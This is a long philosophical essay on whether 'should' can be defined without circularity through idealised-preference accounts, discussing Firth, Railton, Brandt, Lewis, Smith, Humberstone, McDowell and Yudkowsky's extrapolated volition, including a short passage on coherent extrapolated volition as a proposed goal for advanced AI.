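# Can "should" be defined without circularity in terms of idealised preferences?

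## What idealised-preference accounts claim about "should"

Idealised-preference accounts hold that a thing is valuable for a person because that person would favour it after some specified improvement, such as more knowledge, longer reflection or better self-control. Defenders hope to use this idea to define "should" in terms of facts about minds, and so to explain what makes a claim like "you should keep your promise" true. The usual worry is that the definition is circular, because "should" may reappear in the description of the improved person, in the choice of improvements, or when someone asks why the actual person ought to care what the improved one wants.

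Ordinary helpfulness already works in roughly this way. Suppose a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, and you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you have a rough picture of how your friend thinks, and you use it to work out what your friend would ask for if they knew what was in the refrigerator. The example comes from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site that sets out the metaethics of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry also gives harder cases. One person wants revenge on a rival family, but would lose the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another campaigns to outlaw green shoes out of what he takes to be kindness, but would change his mind if he saw a printout of his own emotions and found how much bitterness was in them. In the lemonade case only a belief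 changes and the friend's tastes stay the same, whereas in the other two the want itself disappears. Idealised-preference accounts need both kinds of change, and most of the problems with them start with the second.

### The general form

Most of these accounts fit one formula:

X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after idealisation.

Here A is a person and X is anything a person might want. "Idealisation" stands for a list of improvements, called the idealising conditions. Authors differ over what goes on the list and over whether "favour" means wanting, approving, choosing or planning. "Favour" cannot mean "judge to be valuable", because the right-hand side would then contain the word that the formula is supposed to explain. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) in effect avoids this by defining such theories in terms of pro-attitudes that are neither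 true nor false and that reason does not require of anyone.

Without the words "and because", even someone who thinks that value is independent of what anybody wants could accept the formula. They might say that a fully informed A would favour X because X's value is one of the facts A would know. "If and only if" means that the two sides are true or false together, but leaves open which of them explains the other.

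On the tracking reading of the formula, the ideal person's attitudes are good evidence of a value that would exist anyway. Similarly, a good thermometer reads twenty degrees if and only if the room is at twenty degrees, and the temperature explains the reading. On the constitutive reading, the ideal person's attitudes make the thing valuable, in the way that a winning bid sets the price at an auction. The price is a thousand pounds if and only if the winning bid is a thousand pounds, but here the bid explains the price. Sobel puts the constitutive claim by saying that the relevant desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for someone.

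Only the constitutive reading can yield a definition of "valuable". On the tracking reading, we learn whom to ask about what is valuable, but not what the word means. This distinction doesn't depend on whether people would end up agreeing. Even if every human being, once idealised, would favour the same things, the account would still be constitutive so long as the favouring explained the value.

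Even if wants make things valuable, the wants people actually have can be misguided or missing. A man may want his puppy to be happy only because he doesn't know that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. Another man, whose hand is pinned by a boulder, will die unless he cuts it off. He very much does not want to, though he would want himself to do it if he could consider the matter calmly. A woman may want a colleague to fail and suffer, but wish she did not want this. If actual wants settled the matter, pampering the robot, keeping the hand and the colleague's misery would all be valuable for the people who want them, which hardly anybody believes. Sobel gives an example of a missing want: he imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, but has no desire to taste it. Eating pineapple could still do him good.

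These cases need different corrections. The robot's owner needs to learn a fact. The trapped man needs to be calm, and the account then has to let the preference he would have when calm override a much stronger one that he feels at the time. The woman may already be calm and know everything relevant about her colleague. In her case the account has to give one of her desires priority over another, and it is not obvious that more information would do that.

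### Three questions that "should" can ask

"Should" covers more than what is valuable for a person, which is all the formula covers. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger. The operation would probably leave her somewhat worse off, and the gift may be morally praiseworthy without being required. After settling both points, she still has to decide what to do, all things considered.

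A theory that doesn't distinguish a person's good from her reasons for action has odd implications. If everything an informed person wanted counted as part of her own good, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her good for someone else's, because wanting the sacrifice would make it good for her. Sobel notes that theorists of well-being have usually counted only some informed desires, and have found it hard to say which. Theorists of reasons for action have typically seen no need for this restriction. The donor's concern for the stranger can give her a reason to give whether or not the gift benefits her.

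Roderick Firth set out to explain moral words. Kawall calls Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view that moral truth depends on how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial. The general formula fits this view only if we remove every reference to A, including the phrase "for A", because the observer is not an improved version of anyone in particular. What is right therefore does not vary with whose preferences one starts from.

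Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deliberately gives separate theories of moral rightness and of what is good in itself for a person. His reason is that if whatever a person prized most were automatically a moral value, pets and mementos would have moral value, and an amoral person would be almost conceptually impossible. A person's non-moral good depends on what that person, if fully informed and rational, would want their actual self to want. Moral rightness depends on what would be rational from a social and impersonal standpoint. Railton uses the instrumental conception of reasons for action, on which reasons come from a person's own ends, and he accepts that a rational agent may have no reason to obey morality.

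Yudkowsky uses "right" and "should" for the same thing, which seems to cover both morality and the final question of what to do. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that "should" in a human being stands for a huge computation. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives and much else, including the arguments that would sway the speaker. Because this is not a theory of the speaker's own well-being, an objection that defeats Railton's account of a person's good may not defeat Yudkowsky's account of "right".

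### Why reconstruct "should", and what success would take

Firth, Railton and Yudkowsky all offer reconstructions, accounts that explain in other terms what a normative word refers to while keeping most of its ordinary use. A normative word, such as "should", "right" or "reason", is one we use to settle what to do or favour and not only to describe. The most common motive for a reconstruction is doubt about what else the word could refer to. Arbital describes the rival view as a belief in tiny irreducible tags attached to right actions, and objects that there are no such tags, that brains could not perceive them if there were, and that nobody would have any evident reason to care about them. This is a caricature, since few philosophers who believe in irreducible value think of it as a label stuck to an event, but the objection about caring does not depend on it.

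That complaint leads to a second motive. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) finds it undeniably attractive to link a person's good to her motivations, including those she would have only in hypothetical circumstances. If something could be good for her without any relation to what moves or would move her, why should she take an interest in it? Loeb calls this the problem of alienation.

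A theory of "should" also has to allow that people can be wrong about what they should do. In an example from Arbital, an uneven division of an apple pie might be unfair even if none of the people eating it realises. This could not happen if "right" meant "what I now approve of". Yudkowsky answers a similar objection to his own account in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He suspects that his critic has mistaken what he means by a person's morality for a fixed list of the opinions that the person asserts, which the person could hardly be wrong about.

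Idealised-preference accounts struggle to fully preserve both the room for error and the tie to motivation. The further the improved person is from the actual one, the more the actual person can be mistaken, but the weaker the connection to anything that moves them now. Yudkowsky (2004) describes this gap as "distance" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. At short distance, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it, but at long distance they would find it "blankly incomprehensible", which again raises Loeb's question about why they should take an interest in it.

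A successful reconstruction has to avoid circularity. *The Meaning of Right* tests for this by asking what "right" is if one may not use "good", "desirable", "better", "preferable", "moral" or "should". A definition that appeals to a wise adviser, or to one free of bad influences, does not pass until "wise" and "bad" are explained under the same restriction. The result must also fit ordinary use closely enough that we are still talking about the same thing. Arbital requires that we still value the goods on William Frankena's list, such as life, health and happiness, so a theory on which only paperclips were good would fail. The fit need not be exact. According to Sobel, defenders of idealisation have typically offered tolerable revisions, which keep the central parts of our talk about value and give up whatever nobody can vindicate.

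Authority, which is harder to define, is whatever makes a standard one that we really should follow. Chess has rules, and there are facts about what they forbid, but someone with no interest in chess can ignore them. A definition of "should" that leaves out authority seems to have changed the subject. Railton shows how this can happen with David Hume's "sensible knave", who accepts Hume's definition of justice as a virtue directed at the general welfare. The knave can tell just institutions from those that merely appear just, and he admits that his own attitude is unjust. Then he asks, "But what is that to me?" He has not misunderstood anything, and the definition may be free of circularity and close to ordinary use, but it does not move him.

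Railton claims only that moral standards guide action because applying them serves significant and lasting ends that many people have, though perhaps not everyone. He also thinks that earlier attempts to explain ethics empirically tended either to describe where norms come from but lose recognisable moral force, or to support moral criticism but lose their firm connection with psychology and social theory. Readers who want "should" to bind the knave too will think Railton has conceded that it doesn't, while those who think nothing could bind the knave will think he has given "should" as much authority as it can have.

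### A theory of meaning and a plan for an AI

Yudkowsky's theory of "should" is called extrapolated volition. It holds that when a person asks what is right, the question is about the result of extending their present way of deciding through more knowledge, more argument and better self-understanding. His similarly named coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what to build, not a theory of "should". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are very confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. The AI would act on what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, could think as fast and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips by a machine,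 so the AI would prevent that. If people would still disagree about pizza toppings under these conditions, the AI would leave that choice to them.

One can accept either idea without the other. Someone who believes that value is irreducible might support CEV as a procedure that people with opposed moralities could agree to in advance. Someone who accepts the theory of meaning might think the plan reckless, and Arbital warns against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. Yudkowsky also designed CEV as a starting point, to be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured something else entirely. That makes sense for a plan, but it is hard to imagine a definition working that way.

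Circularity also poses a different problem for the plan than for a definition of "right". Arbital concedes that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem value-laden. For the plan this is an engineering difficulty, and the suggested remedy is to first build a machine that learns what people mean by their instructions, then instruct it to carry out CEV. That remedy would not help a definition of "right", which fails to explain rightness if we already need the idea of rightness to understand its terms.

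### From Firth to the present

Ideal observer theories predate Firth's 1952 paper, which gave the moral version its best-known modern form. Kawall notes that philosophers have read both David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists. Sobel finds a source for the version about a person's own good in John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options judge between them. Richard Brandt adopted Firth's approach in his early work. John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Brandt in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) then explained a person's good in terms of informed desire, while the "archangel" in R. M. Hare's work served as an ideal observer. After Railton's 1986 article, David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) and Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) developed comparable accounts of practical reasons. Loeb's examination of full-information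 theories followed in 1995. Yudkowsky published his proposal for AI in 2004 and *The Meaning of Right* in 2008, both outside the philosophy journals, though Arbital names Rawls, John Harsanyi, Railton and Frank Jackson among the nearest academic antecedents of his theory. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that defenders of the constitutive reading have no good reason to idealise, and Sobel replied in 2009. Debate over Railton's formula has continued, most recently in Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, which *Organon F* accepted in February 2025.

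## When a definition is circular, and when that is a fault

If a dictionary defined "valuable" as "having value", the entry would be true, but nobody would learn anything from it. So a circular definition can be true and still be faulty. Repeating the defined word is not always a fault, because some definitions that repeat it still give us a way to find out whether it applies. A definition can also fail to give us a way to find out even if it never repeats the word.

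*Two Types of Circularity* (Humberstone 1997) distinguishes two ways a definition can be circular. It is analytically circular if the defined term appears in it. It is inferentially circular if we cannot find out whether its conditions hold without first knowing whether the defined term applies. Humberstone illustrates the difference with the theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. On a simple version, a pensioner is the same person as the girl who won a race sixty years ago if she remembers winning it. This condition doesn't contain the words "same person", so the definition isn't analytically circular. But only the girl who won can really remember winning, while anyone else merely seems to remember. The definition is therefore inferentially circular, because we would have to know that the pensioner was the girl before we could establish that her memory is genuine.

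If we required only that she seem to remember, we could check by talking to her, but a deluded man who seems to remember commanding the British army at Waterloo would then be the Duke of Wellington. This condition is easy to check because it doesn't guarantee that the person who seems to remember doing something is the person who did it.

### Confirming and falsifying

Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, pointed out that checking a definition's conditions can mean confirming them or falsifying them. Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of 'Good' and the Good of Circular Definitions*, uses this distinction to state the ban on inferential circularity. A definition of the form "x is F if and only if x is N" breaks the ban if either we can't confirm that x is N until we have confirmed that x is F, or we can't show that x isn't N until we have shown that x isn't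 F.

Garcia retells two examples from Burgess, about a cow called Bessie:

- x is a cow if and only if King Charles knows that x is a cow.
- x is a cow if and only if King Charles believes that x is a cow.

Both definitions are analytically circular. Nobody can know what is false, so to confirm that the king knows Bessie is a cow, we have to go to the farm and check that she is one. But we can falsify the claim without seeing Bessie if the king has never formed any belief about her, which we can discover at Buckingham Palace. The "knows" definition therefore violates only the part of the ban that concerns confirming.

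The "believes" definition violates neither half of the requirement. The king could believe that Bessie is a cow even if she were a horse, so we can find out what he believes without finding out what she is. Humberstone calls this a protective embedding. The defined term occurs inside a report of belief or appearance, and we can check the report without settling whether the term applies.

A protective embedding does nothing to make a definition true. Cows existed before King Charles, and he could mistake a bull for a cow in bad light. Replacing "knows" with "believes" gave us something to check, but it also removed the link between the king's state of mind and what the animal is. To restore that link, we would have to describe the believer in a way that made his beliefs reliable, and the defined term could easily reappear in that description.

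Colour is a more serious example. On the account that Burgess defends, something is red if and only if it appears red to suitable observers under normal circumstances. The second "red" is not a problem because it follows "appears", and we can tell that a white wall appears red under a red lamp without knowing its real colour. The account's accuracy then depends on what "suitable" and "normal" mean. If we define a suitable observer as anyone to whom red things appear red, we need to know which things are red before we can pick our observers. We avoid this problem if we define suitable observers as people who can tell apart the colour samples that most people can tell apart.

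Burgess thinks that definitions of this kind fail Humberstone's test if we apply it to their truth conditions, and he concludes that the test is too demanding. When we draw inferences about colour in everyday life, we aim to be warranted in asserting something, which is a lower standard than establishing that it is true. Someone who sees a tomato in ordinary daylight may call it red without first proving that the light and her eyes are normal. An idealised-preference account probably can't make much use of this point. We are often in ordinary daylight, but nobody has ever been fully informed, so we have no everyday verdicts to accept until we find a reason to doubt them.

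### The test applied to an ideal judge

The definition "x is right if and only if an ideal judge would judge x right" is analytically circular. This need not be a fault, because the second "right" only describes the judge's verdict, and we can often find out what people judge right without settling whether they are correct. A historian, for example, can establish that a Roman senator thought slavery permissible without deciding whether it was.

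Whether the definition as a whole passes depends on what "ideal" means. Suppose an ideal judge is one who has an opinion on every moral question and is always correct. We couldn't find out whether this judge would approve of lying to a dying man without first finding out whether the lie was right. This is worse than the example of what King Charles knows, where we could at least falsify the condition by finding that the king had no opinion. Now suppose an ideal judge is someone who knows all the non-moral facts, isn't tired and has nothing to gain from the outcome. This description doesn't mention rightness. We will never meet such a judge, but psychologists could in principle predict the verdict without relying on any moral view about lying.

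Words like "virtuous" are harder to classify. If a virtuous judge is one who reliably does what is right, then spelling out the description brings "right" back into the definition. If we can explain virtue without mentioning rightness, the definition isn't circular, but it still explains one normative word by another. That might be useful to someone who understands virtue and is puzzled by rightness, though not to someone who wonders whether any normative word refers to anything.

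A protective embedding also leaves a problem about meaning. According to the definition, when the ideal judge judges that the lie is right, the judge is thinking that an ideal judge would judge the lie right. The same applies to what that second judge would be thinking. However many times we substitute the definition into itself, we never reach a thought that we could explain to somebody who didn't already understand "right". With colour the regress seems to stop, because we can have the familiar experience of something's looking red without thinking about observers. It is much less clear that there is a distinctive experience of something's seeming right that we could identify without using the word "right".

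### Four places where "should" can return

Idealised-preference accounts can try to stop this regress by asking what the ideal person would want rather than what they would judge. Suppose that, on one such account, the woman deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger should give it if and only if she would, if calm and fully informed, want herself to give it. The definition could still rely on "should" in four places: the response asked of the ideal person, the idealising conditions, the choice of those conditions, and the authority of the result.

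The response in this definition is wanting, which seems safe from circularity because babies want milk without having any idea of what they should do. "Approving" is less safe, because approving of a donation may just be thinking that it is the right thing to do. A theorist may also feel pressure to add to wanting, since the informed woman might have only a passing urge to give the kidney, and we don't think an urge settles what she should do. If we then count only the wants she regards as justified, we have put a normative word, "justified", into the response.

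The idealising conditions, calm and full information, look descriptive, whereas "reasonable" or "free from distorting influences" would bring back the problem of the wise adviser.

Even if every condition is descriptive, the theorist has to choose which conditions to include. The woman could be fully informed and calm, or fully informed and frightened, and she might want different things in the two states. If the theorist consults the calm woman because calm people see more clearly what they should do, then the theorist has used "should" to choose the condition, although the word doesn't appear in the definition. The justification for the definition is then circular, but the definition itself isn't. Asking the calm woman whether calm was the right choice may not help, since the frightened woman might equally endorse fear.

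Finally, suppose that the calm and informed woman would want herself to give the kidney. The actual woman, who is frightened of the operation, asks why that should matter to her. We can't answer that people should do what their informed selves would want, because the definition was supposed to explain this "should".

Humberstone's test applies only to the wording of a definition, so it can detect a "should" in the response or the conditions, but not one in the choice of conditions or the authority of the result. An account could therefore be free of both kinds of circularity and still leave "should" partly unexplained.

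### Explaining value and response together

Some philosophers think that we can't describe the response without using the value word, and that this is not a fault. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, uses humour as an example. We might hope to explain what is funny as whatever we respond to in a certain way. The response can't just be an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh when they are embarrassed. It has to be amusement, and perhaps amusement is just finding something funny. McDowell doesn't commit himself to this, but if it is true, we can't pick out the response without the concept we hoped to explain by it.

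McDowell is arguing against Simon Blackburn, who holds that we project our sentiments on to a world that contains no values. Blackburn contrasts realists, who think moral features are the parents of our sentiments, with followers of Hume, who think they are the children. McDowell suggests that the two might be siblings. David Wiggins similarly calls psychological states and their objects "equal and reciprocal partners". On what McDowell calls the no-priority view, neither the value nor the response comes first in the order of explanation, and we understand both together. The view is therefore incompatible with both the tracking and the constitutive readings of the general formula, since each puts one of the two first.

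A no-priority view need not be inferentially circular. Wiggins thinks that sentiments involve evaluating their objects, so "value" turns up again when he explains what a sentiment is. But this embedding is protective, because we can know that somebody values a thing without knowing whether it is valuable. Whether the view is circular depends more on how it connects the value to the response. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism*, a paper on McDowell's dispute with Bernard Williams, distinguishes two versions. In one, a valuable thing is disposed to elicit a response. In the other, it merits the response, and we explain someone's responding as a case of things being as they rationally ought to be. The second version allows that a joke can be funny when nobody laughs and that cruelty can be bad when nobody minds, but it uses "ought" without a protective embedding.

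Blackburn objected, in a 1985 essay that McDowell quotes, that such answers avoid the obvious task of explaining how moralising, or finding things funny, fits into the world as we otherwise understand it. Citing moral truths is beside the point, he argued, because no theory connects those truths to how we know them. The same complaint applies to the ideal judge. Even if it is true that x is right if and only if a good judge would judge it right, we still want to know what anyone is doing when they judge something right, and the formula uses that idea without explaining it. Blackburn's later article *Circles, finks, smells and biconditionals* (1993) is about "if and only if" statements of this kind.

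McDowell replies that working from inside ethics does not mean treating any particular verdict as beyond criticism. He also asks what entitles Blackburn to assume, before the inquiry into moral truth has begun, an inventory of the world that leaves out values. In his view, the real threat to moral truth is that our moral concepts might be too crude to distinguish giving someone a reason from manipulating them. We can answer that threat only by using those concepts and seeing how well they hold up.

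McDowell's reply may succeed against the demand for foundations, but it doesn't give Blackburn the explanation he asked for, and McDowell doesn't claim that it does. Blackburn's complaint still holds for anyone who wants a reconstruction of "should".

Another argument is that any attempt to start from outside is bound to fail. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, complains that recent writers dismiss no-priority views as circular while barely engaging with McDowell's arguments. She discusses Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who try to explain values such as the shameful in terms of emotions that psychology can identify. In one of their cases, Ben is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this has no bearing on whether his shame is fitting. Yao thinks Beth may mean that someone with the right kind of values,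 whose self-esteem depended only on what they were responsible for, would see the situation accurately and feel no shame. On this reading, Beth is appealing to an ideal judge, and her description of that judge uses the word "right" without defining it.

Yao holds that nobody can grasp a concept like "shameful" without at least partly accepting the values that give it its point. If so, a description that tries to do without those values will either miss the concept or rely on them without anyone noticing. She thinks D'Arms and Jacobson, for example, must take an ethical stance to decide that anger responds to offences rather than to wrongdoing or obstruction. That isn't obvious. If people usually stop being angry once they learn that someone got in their way by accident, that is psychological evidence that anger isn't simply a response to obstruction. Yao is more persuasive about which of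 these responses ought to guide us, since psychology alone can't settle that question.

### A circular definition of value

The most explicit defence of a circular definition grew out of a puzzle about reasons. According to the fitting-attitude analysis, something is valuable if and only if there are reasons to favour it, for example by admiring or desiring it. This explains "value" in terms of "reason", so it was never meant to avoid normative words. The puzzle comes from Roger Crisp's case of a demon who will punish you severely unless you desire a saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to desire the mud even though it is worthless.

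In *Buck-passing and the right kind of reasons*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2006) look for a way to exclude such reasons without mentioning value. One proposal is to count only reasons that come from the object and not from the attitude. But one of the saucer's properties is that desiring it will spare you the punishment. Jonas Olson proposed excluding any reason whose statement refers to the attitude at all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that an admirable person can be more admirable for not caring whether anyone admires him. This is a good reason for admiring him, and we can't state it without mentioning admiration.

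Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that if every such attempt fails, we could define the right reasons as those that invoke the properties that make the object valuable. The threat of punishment doesn't make the mud valuable, so it doesn't provide a reason of the right kind. In effect, the definition is now that a thing is valuable if and only if the properties that make it valuable give us reasons to favour it. They admit that this is inferentially circular, and more seriously so than Wiggins's account, but think we can tolerate the circle.

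Garcia argues that they conceded too much. In his view, a property can contribute towards making a thing valuable even if the thing is not valuable. For example, the contrast of blue and orange in a crudely executed painting may contribute towards making it beautiful, even though the painting is not beautiful in any respect. If "properties that make it valuable" means only "properties that contribute towards its value", we can confirm that the painting has them before we decide whether it has any value.

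One might object that a painting with a feature that counts towards beauty must be beautiful, or at least good, in that respect. Garcia replies that it may be a good thing that the painting has those colours, because it could so easily have been beautiful, without the painting itself being good in any way. He admits that this is largely a matter of intuition. But even if he is right, we would have to know that such contrasts count towards beauty, and we don't learn that from the definition. He has shown at most that we can apply the definition to an object without first knowing whether that object is valuable, though we still need to know a good deal about value.

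### What someone can learn from a circle

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen recommend circular definitions for people who already have the concepts but are unclear how they fit together. Fluent speakers can likewise learn from a grammar rule they already follow. Someone who has considered the demon may notice for the first time that the benefits of admiring a thing don't show that the thing is admirable, and this could correct a mistake. Burgess adds that a circular definition can reveal where we need something other than a definition. For example, the account of red mentions appearing red, which shows that a person has to have seen red things to master the concept fully.

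The circular definition could not teach "valuable" to someone who had no idea what it meant, or answer someone who doubted that anything was valuable. Krister Bykvist, who also defends the definition, questions whether it is an analysis or just an informative truth about the concept. Garcia is willing to call it a non-reductive analysis. Either way, it isn't a reconstruction, because it doesn't say in other terms what "valuable" refers to. It also openly uses normative words, which *The Meaning of Right* prohibits.

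Theorists who appeal to idealised preferences have less reason than theorists of humour to accept a circular definition. McDowell's argument about amusement depends on our being unable to identify amusement without using the concept of the funny. But we can identify wants without using the concept of "should", by looking at what people pursue, what they avoid and what they give up in exchange. The argument would apply to wanting only if wanting something, in the relevant sense, had to include thinking it worth having.

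## Describing the ideal adviser without normative words

We can describe wanting without the word "should", but an account also has to describe the person who does the wanting. Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith each wrote such a description, and most of them tried to keep normative words out of it.

### Five descriptions

Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. The observer has no interests or emotions directed at particular people or things, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Roughly, an act is right if this observer would approve of it, where approval must be a psychological reaction and not the judgement that the act is right. Calling the observer impartial might have brought in a moral idea, because an impartial judge ignores what a judge ought to ignore. Firth instead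 specifies the absence of certain interests and emotions, which a psychologist could look for. The word "normal" is more doubtful. It is still normative if it means healthy or sound, and if it means typical, an observer typical of a cruel population would be cruel.

Brandt defined "good" as "rational to desire", and a rational desire as one that a person would have after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient draws on the accepted science of the day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. He then vividly and repeatedly pictures each piece of this information that would affect some particular desire. A smoker, for example, might keep imagining his lungs in thirty years' time. The restriction to particular desires would exclude the general dullness that comes from hours of hard thinking about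 anything. Nobody tells the patient what to want, and "rational" is only a name for the desires that result. But Brandt also required the picturing to be ideally vivid and to happen at an appropriate time, and neither phrase is obviously descriptive.

Railton's adviser is the actual person as he would be with complete knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, unlimited imagination, and no failures of instrumental reasoning. He is rational only in the sense that he chooses effective means to his ends. The person's good depends on what this adviser would want the actual person to want.

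Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes these to be conditions of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. For Lewis, valuing something is wanting to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't wants the drug without valuing it.

In the opening paper of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith defined a right act as one that the agent would desire to do if she deliberated according to certain principles of reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he instead described the ideal person as someone with no ignorance or error about how to achieve her ends, whose desires are suitably general and as coherent and unified as possible. On this account, something is desirable if everyone who fitted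 this description would converge on wanting it.

| Account | Response | Idealising conditions | Normative words that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth (1952) | Approval of an act | All non-moral facts, vividly pictured; no particular interests or emotions; consistency; otherwise normal | "Normal" |
| Brandt (1979) | A desire that the process leaves in place | Repeated, vivid exposure to available facts and logic | "Ideally" vivid, "appropriate" time |
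| Railton (1986) | Wanting the actual self to want something | Full information, unlimited imagination, no instrumental errors | "Rational", in a purely instrumental sense |
| Lewis (1989) | Wanting to want | Fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | None on the surface |
| Smith (1989) | Desire to do the act | Deliberation by valid principles of reason that correspond to moral principles | "Reason", "valid" |
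| Smith (1994) | A desire on which all such people would converge | Knowledge of means to ends; general, coherent and unified desires | "Fully rational", "suitably" general |

### Why Railton's ideal self gives advice

In Railton's example, Lonnie has fallen ill while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him worse, or that clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of him, knows all this, so he has no wish to see a doctor for a diagnosis. If Lonnie's good consisted of whatever Lonnie-Plus wanted for himself, seeing a doctor would not be good for Lonnie. Removing someone's ignorance also removes the needs that come from it, such as the need to ask for help or to study mathematics. Railton therefore asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, supposing Lonnie-Plus were to find himself in Lonnie's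 position.

This supposition also helps Railton avoid circularity. Knowing everything about Lonnie doesn't guarantee that an adviser will care about him, and requiring the adviser to want what is best for Lonnie would put "best" into the definition. An adviser who imagines being in Lonnie's position needs only to care about himself.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, describes a man who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. In the long run, an apple would give him more pleasure than a chocolate. His ideal self would eat the apple, but the man, with the chocolate in front of him, can resist it only by a painful effort, perhaps by pinching himself. If the pain is too great, his ideal self will not want him to eat the apple. Smith concludes that what we have reason to do depends on the ideal self's advice, not its example.

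### What "full information" leaves open

Everyday cases make it seem obvious that information improves our wants. Loeb mentions a thirsty man who stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison, and someone who stops wanting to see a man hanged on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case, one fact corrects one mistake. Full-information theorists extend the idea to all the relevant facts at once, which makes it less clear what the person is supposed to go through.

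Velleman objects to Brandt that the same fact can be represented in many ways, which may affect our desires differently. Suppose donating a kidney kills one donor in five thousand. A woman deciding whether to donate could picture 4,999 people going home from hospital, or one family at a funeral. Both pictures are accurate and vivid, but they may leave her wanting different things. A defender of Brandt might complain that picturing the funeral gives a small risk more weight than it deserves, and ask for an undistorted representation. But "deserves" is a normative word, and "undistorted" relies on the same idea. The defender could instead count only the desires that would survive every accurate representation. This condition is descriptive, but very few desires might meet it, and the woman might be left with no preference about the operation.

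Choices between whole lives raise a further difficulty. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the hope for a "birds-eye point of view" on our possible lives that would include the points of view we would have while living them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, notes that full-information accounts require us to comprehend these lives both intellectually and imaginatively. For example, a woman might be able to become either an enclosed nun or a travelling comedian. Part of what the convent is like for a nun who entered at eighteen is that she has never stood on a stage. An adviser who has already lived the comedian's life and remembers it cannot find out what the convent is like for that nun.

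If the adviser lost her memories between lives and recovered them all at the end, she would still have a particular temperament when she recovered them, and a shy person and a gregarious one may remember the same evening on stage very differently. Rosati doubts that one person could occupy all these points of view, since the traits that make one available may rule out another. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers versions with continuous memory and with amnesia, and judges the whole approach unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his diagnosis that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

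We could give the adviser the actual woman's temperament, which we can describe without normative words. But if she is severely depressed, her temperament may itself need correcting, and we will want to say that the adviser should remember the lives "properly". We might also discard any of the adviser's wants that seem unreasonable. However, Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. If Griffin is right, we can't use "reasonable" to explain "good".

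The difficulty Sobel and Rosati raise is serious for a theory that ranks whole lives by what a single judge would prefer. It hardly affects Railton's milk example, because Lonnie-Plus can know that Lonnie needs water without comparing incompatible personalities. But theorists wanted to define a person's good in general, and the cases in which people most need advice often involve becoming a different sort of person.

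### A truthful novel that turns altruists into egoists

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns altruists into egoists. Suppose Clara, who gives a tenth of her income to famine relief, reads it. It contains accurate scenes of exhausted aid workers and failed projects, and dwells on the holidays and quiet evenings that donors give up. When she finishes, she no longer wants to help strangers, and she is glad she read the book. Has the novel improved or corrupted her?

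Clara believes nothing false, so a ban on error doesn't exclude the novel. Requiring vivid acquaintance seems to favour it, since she now knows better what aid work is like. We could object that the book is one-sided and make her read about children who recovered as well, but then we have to decide how many pages they should get. We might divide the pages according to the number of people affected. That rule is descriptive, but it favours the altruist, who thinks that every person counts equally, over the egoist, who thinks that most of the book should be about Clara.

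We could also ignore any change that depends on the book's style. If a plain report of the same facts would have left Clara as generous as before, we could attribute her change to the prose. This would exclude changes caused by a novel that worked by something like hypnosis. It would also exclude many changes that we welcome, because a plain report about lung disease may leave a smoker unmoved. This is why Brandt asked for vividness.

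Now suppose that an equally truthful and well-written novel turns an egoist into an altruist. Any condition on truth, vividness or style will admit both books or exclude both. Most of us would call one change corruption and the other moral growth, because we already have a view about altruism. A purely descriptive condition can admit or exclude either novel, but meeting it doesn't show that a reader is a better judge of what to want.

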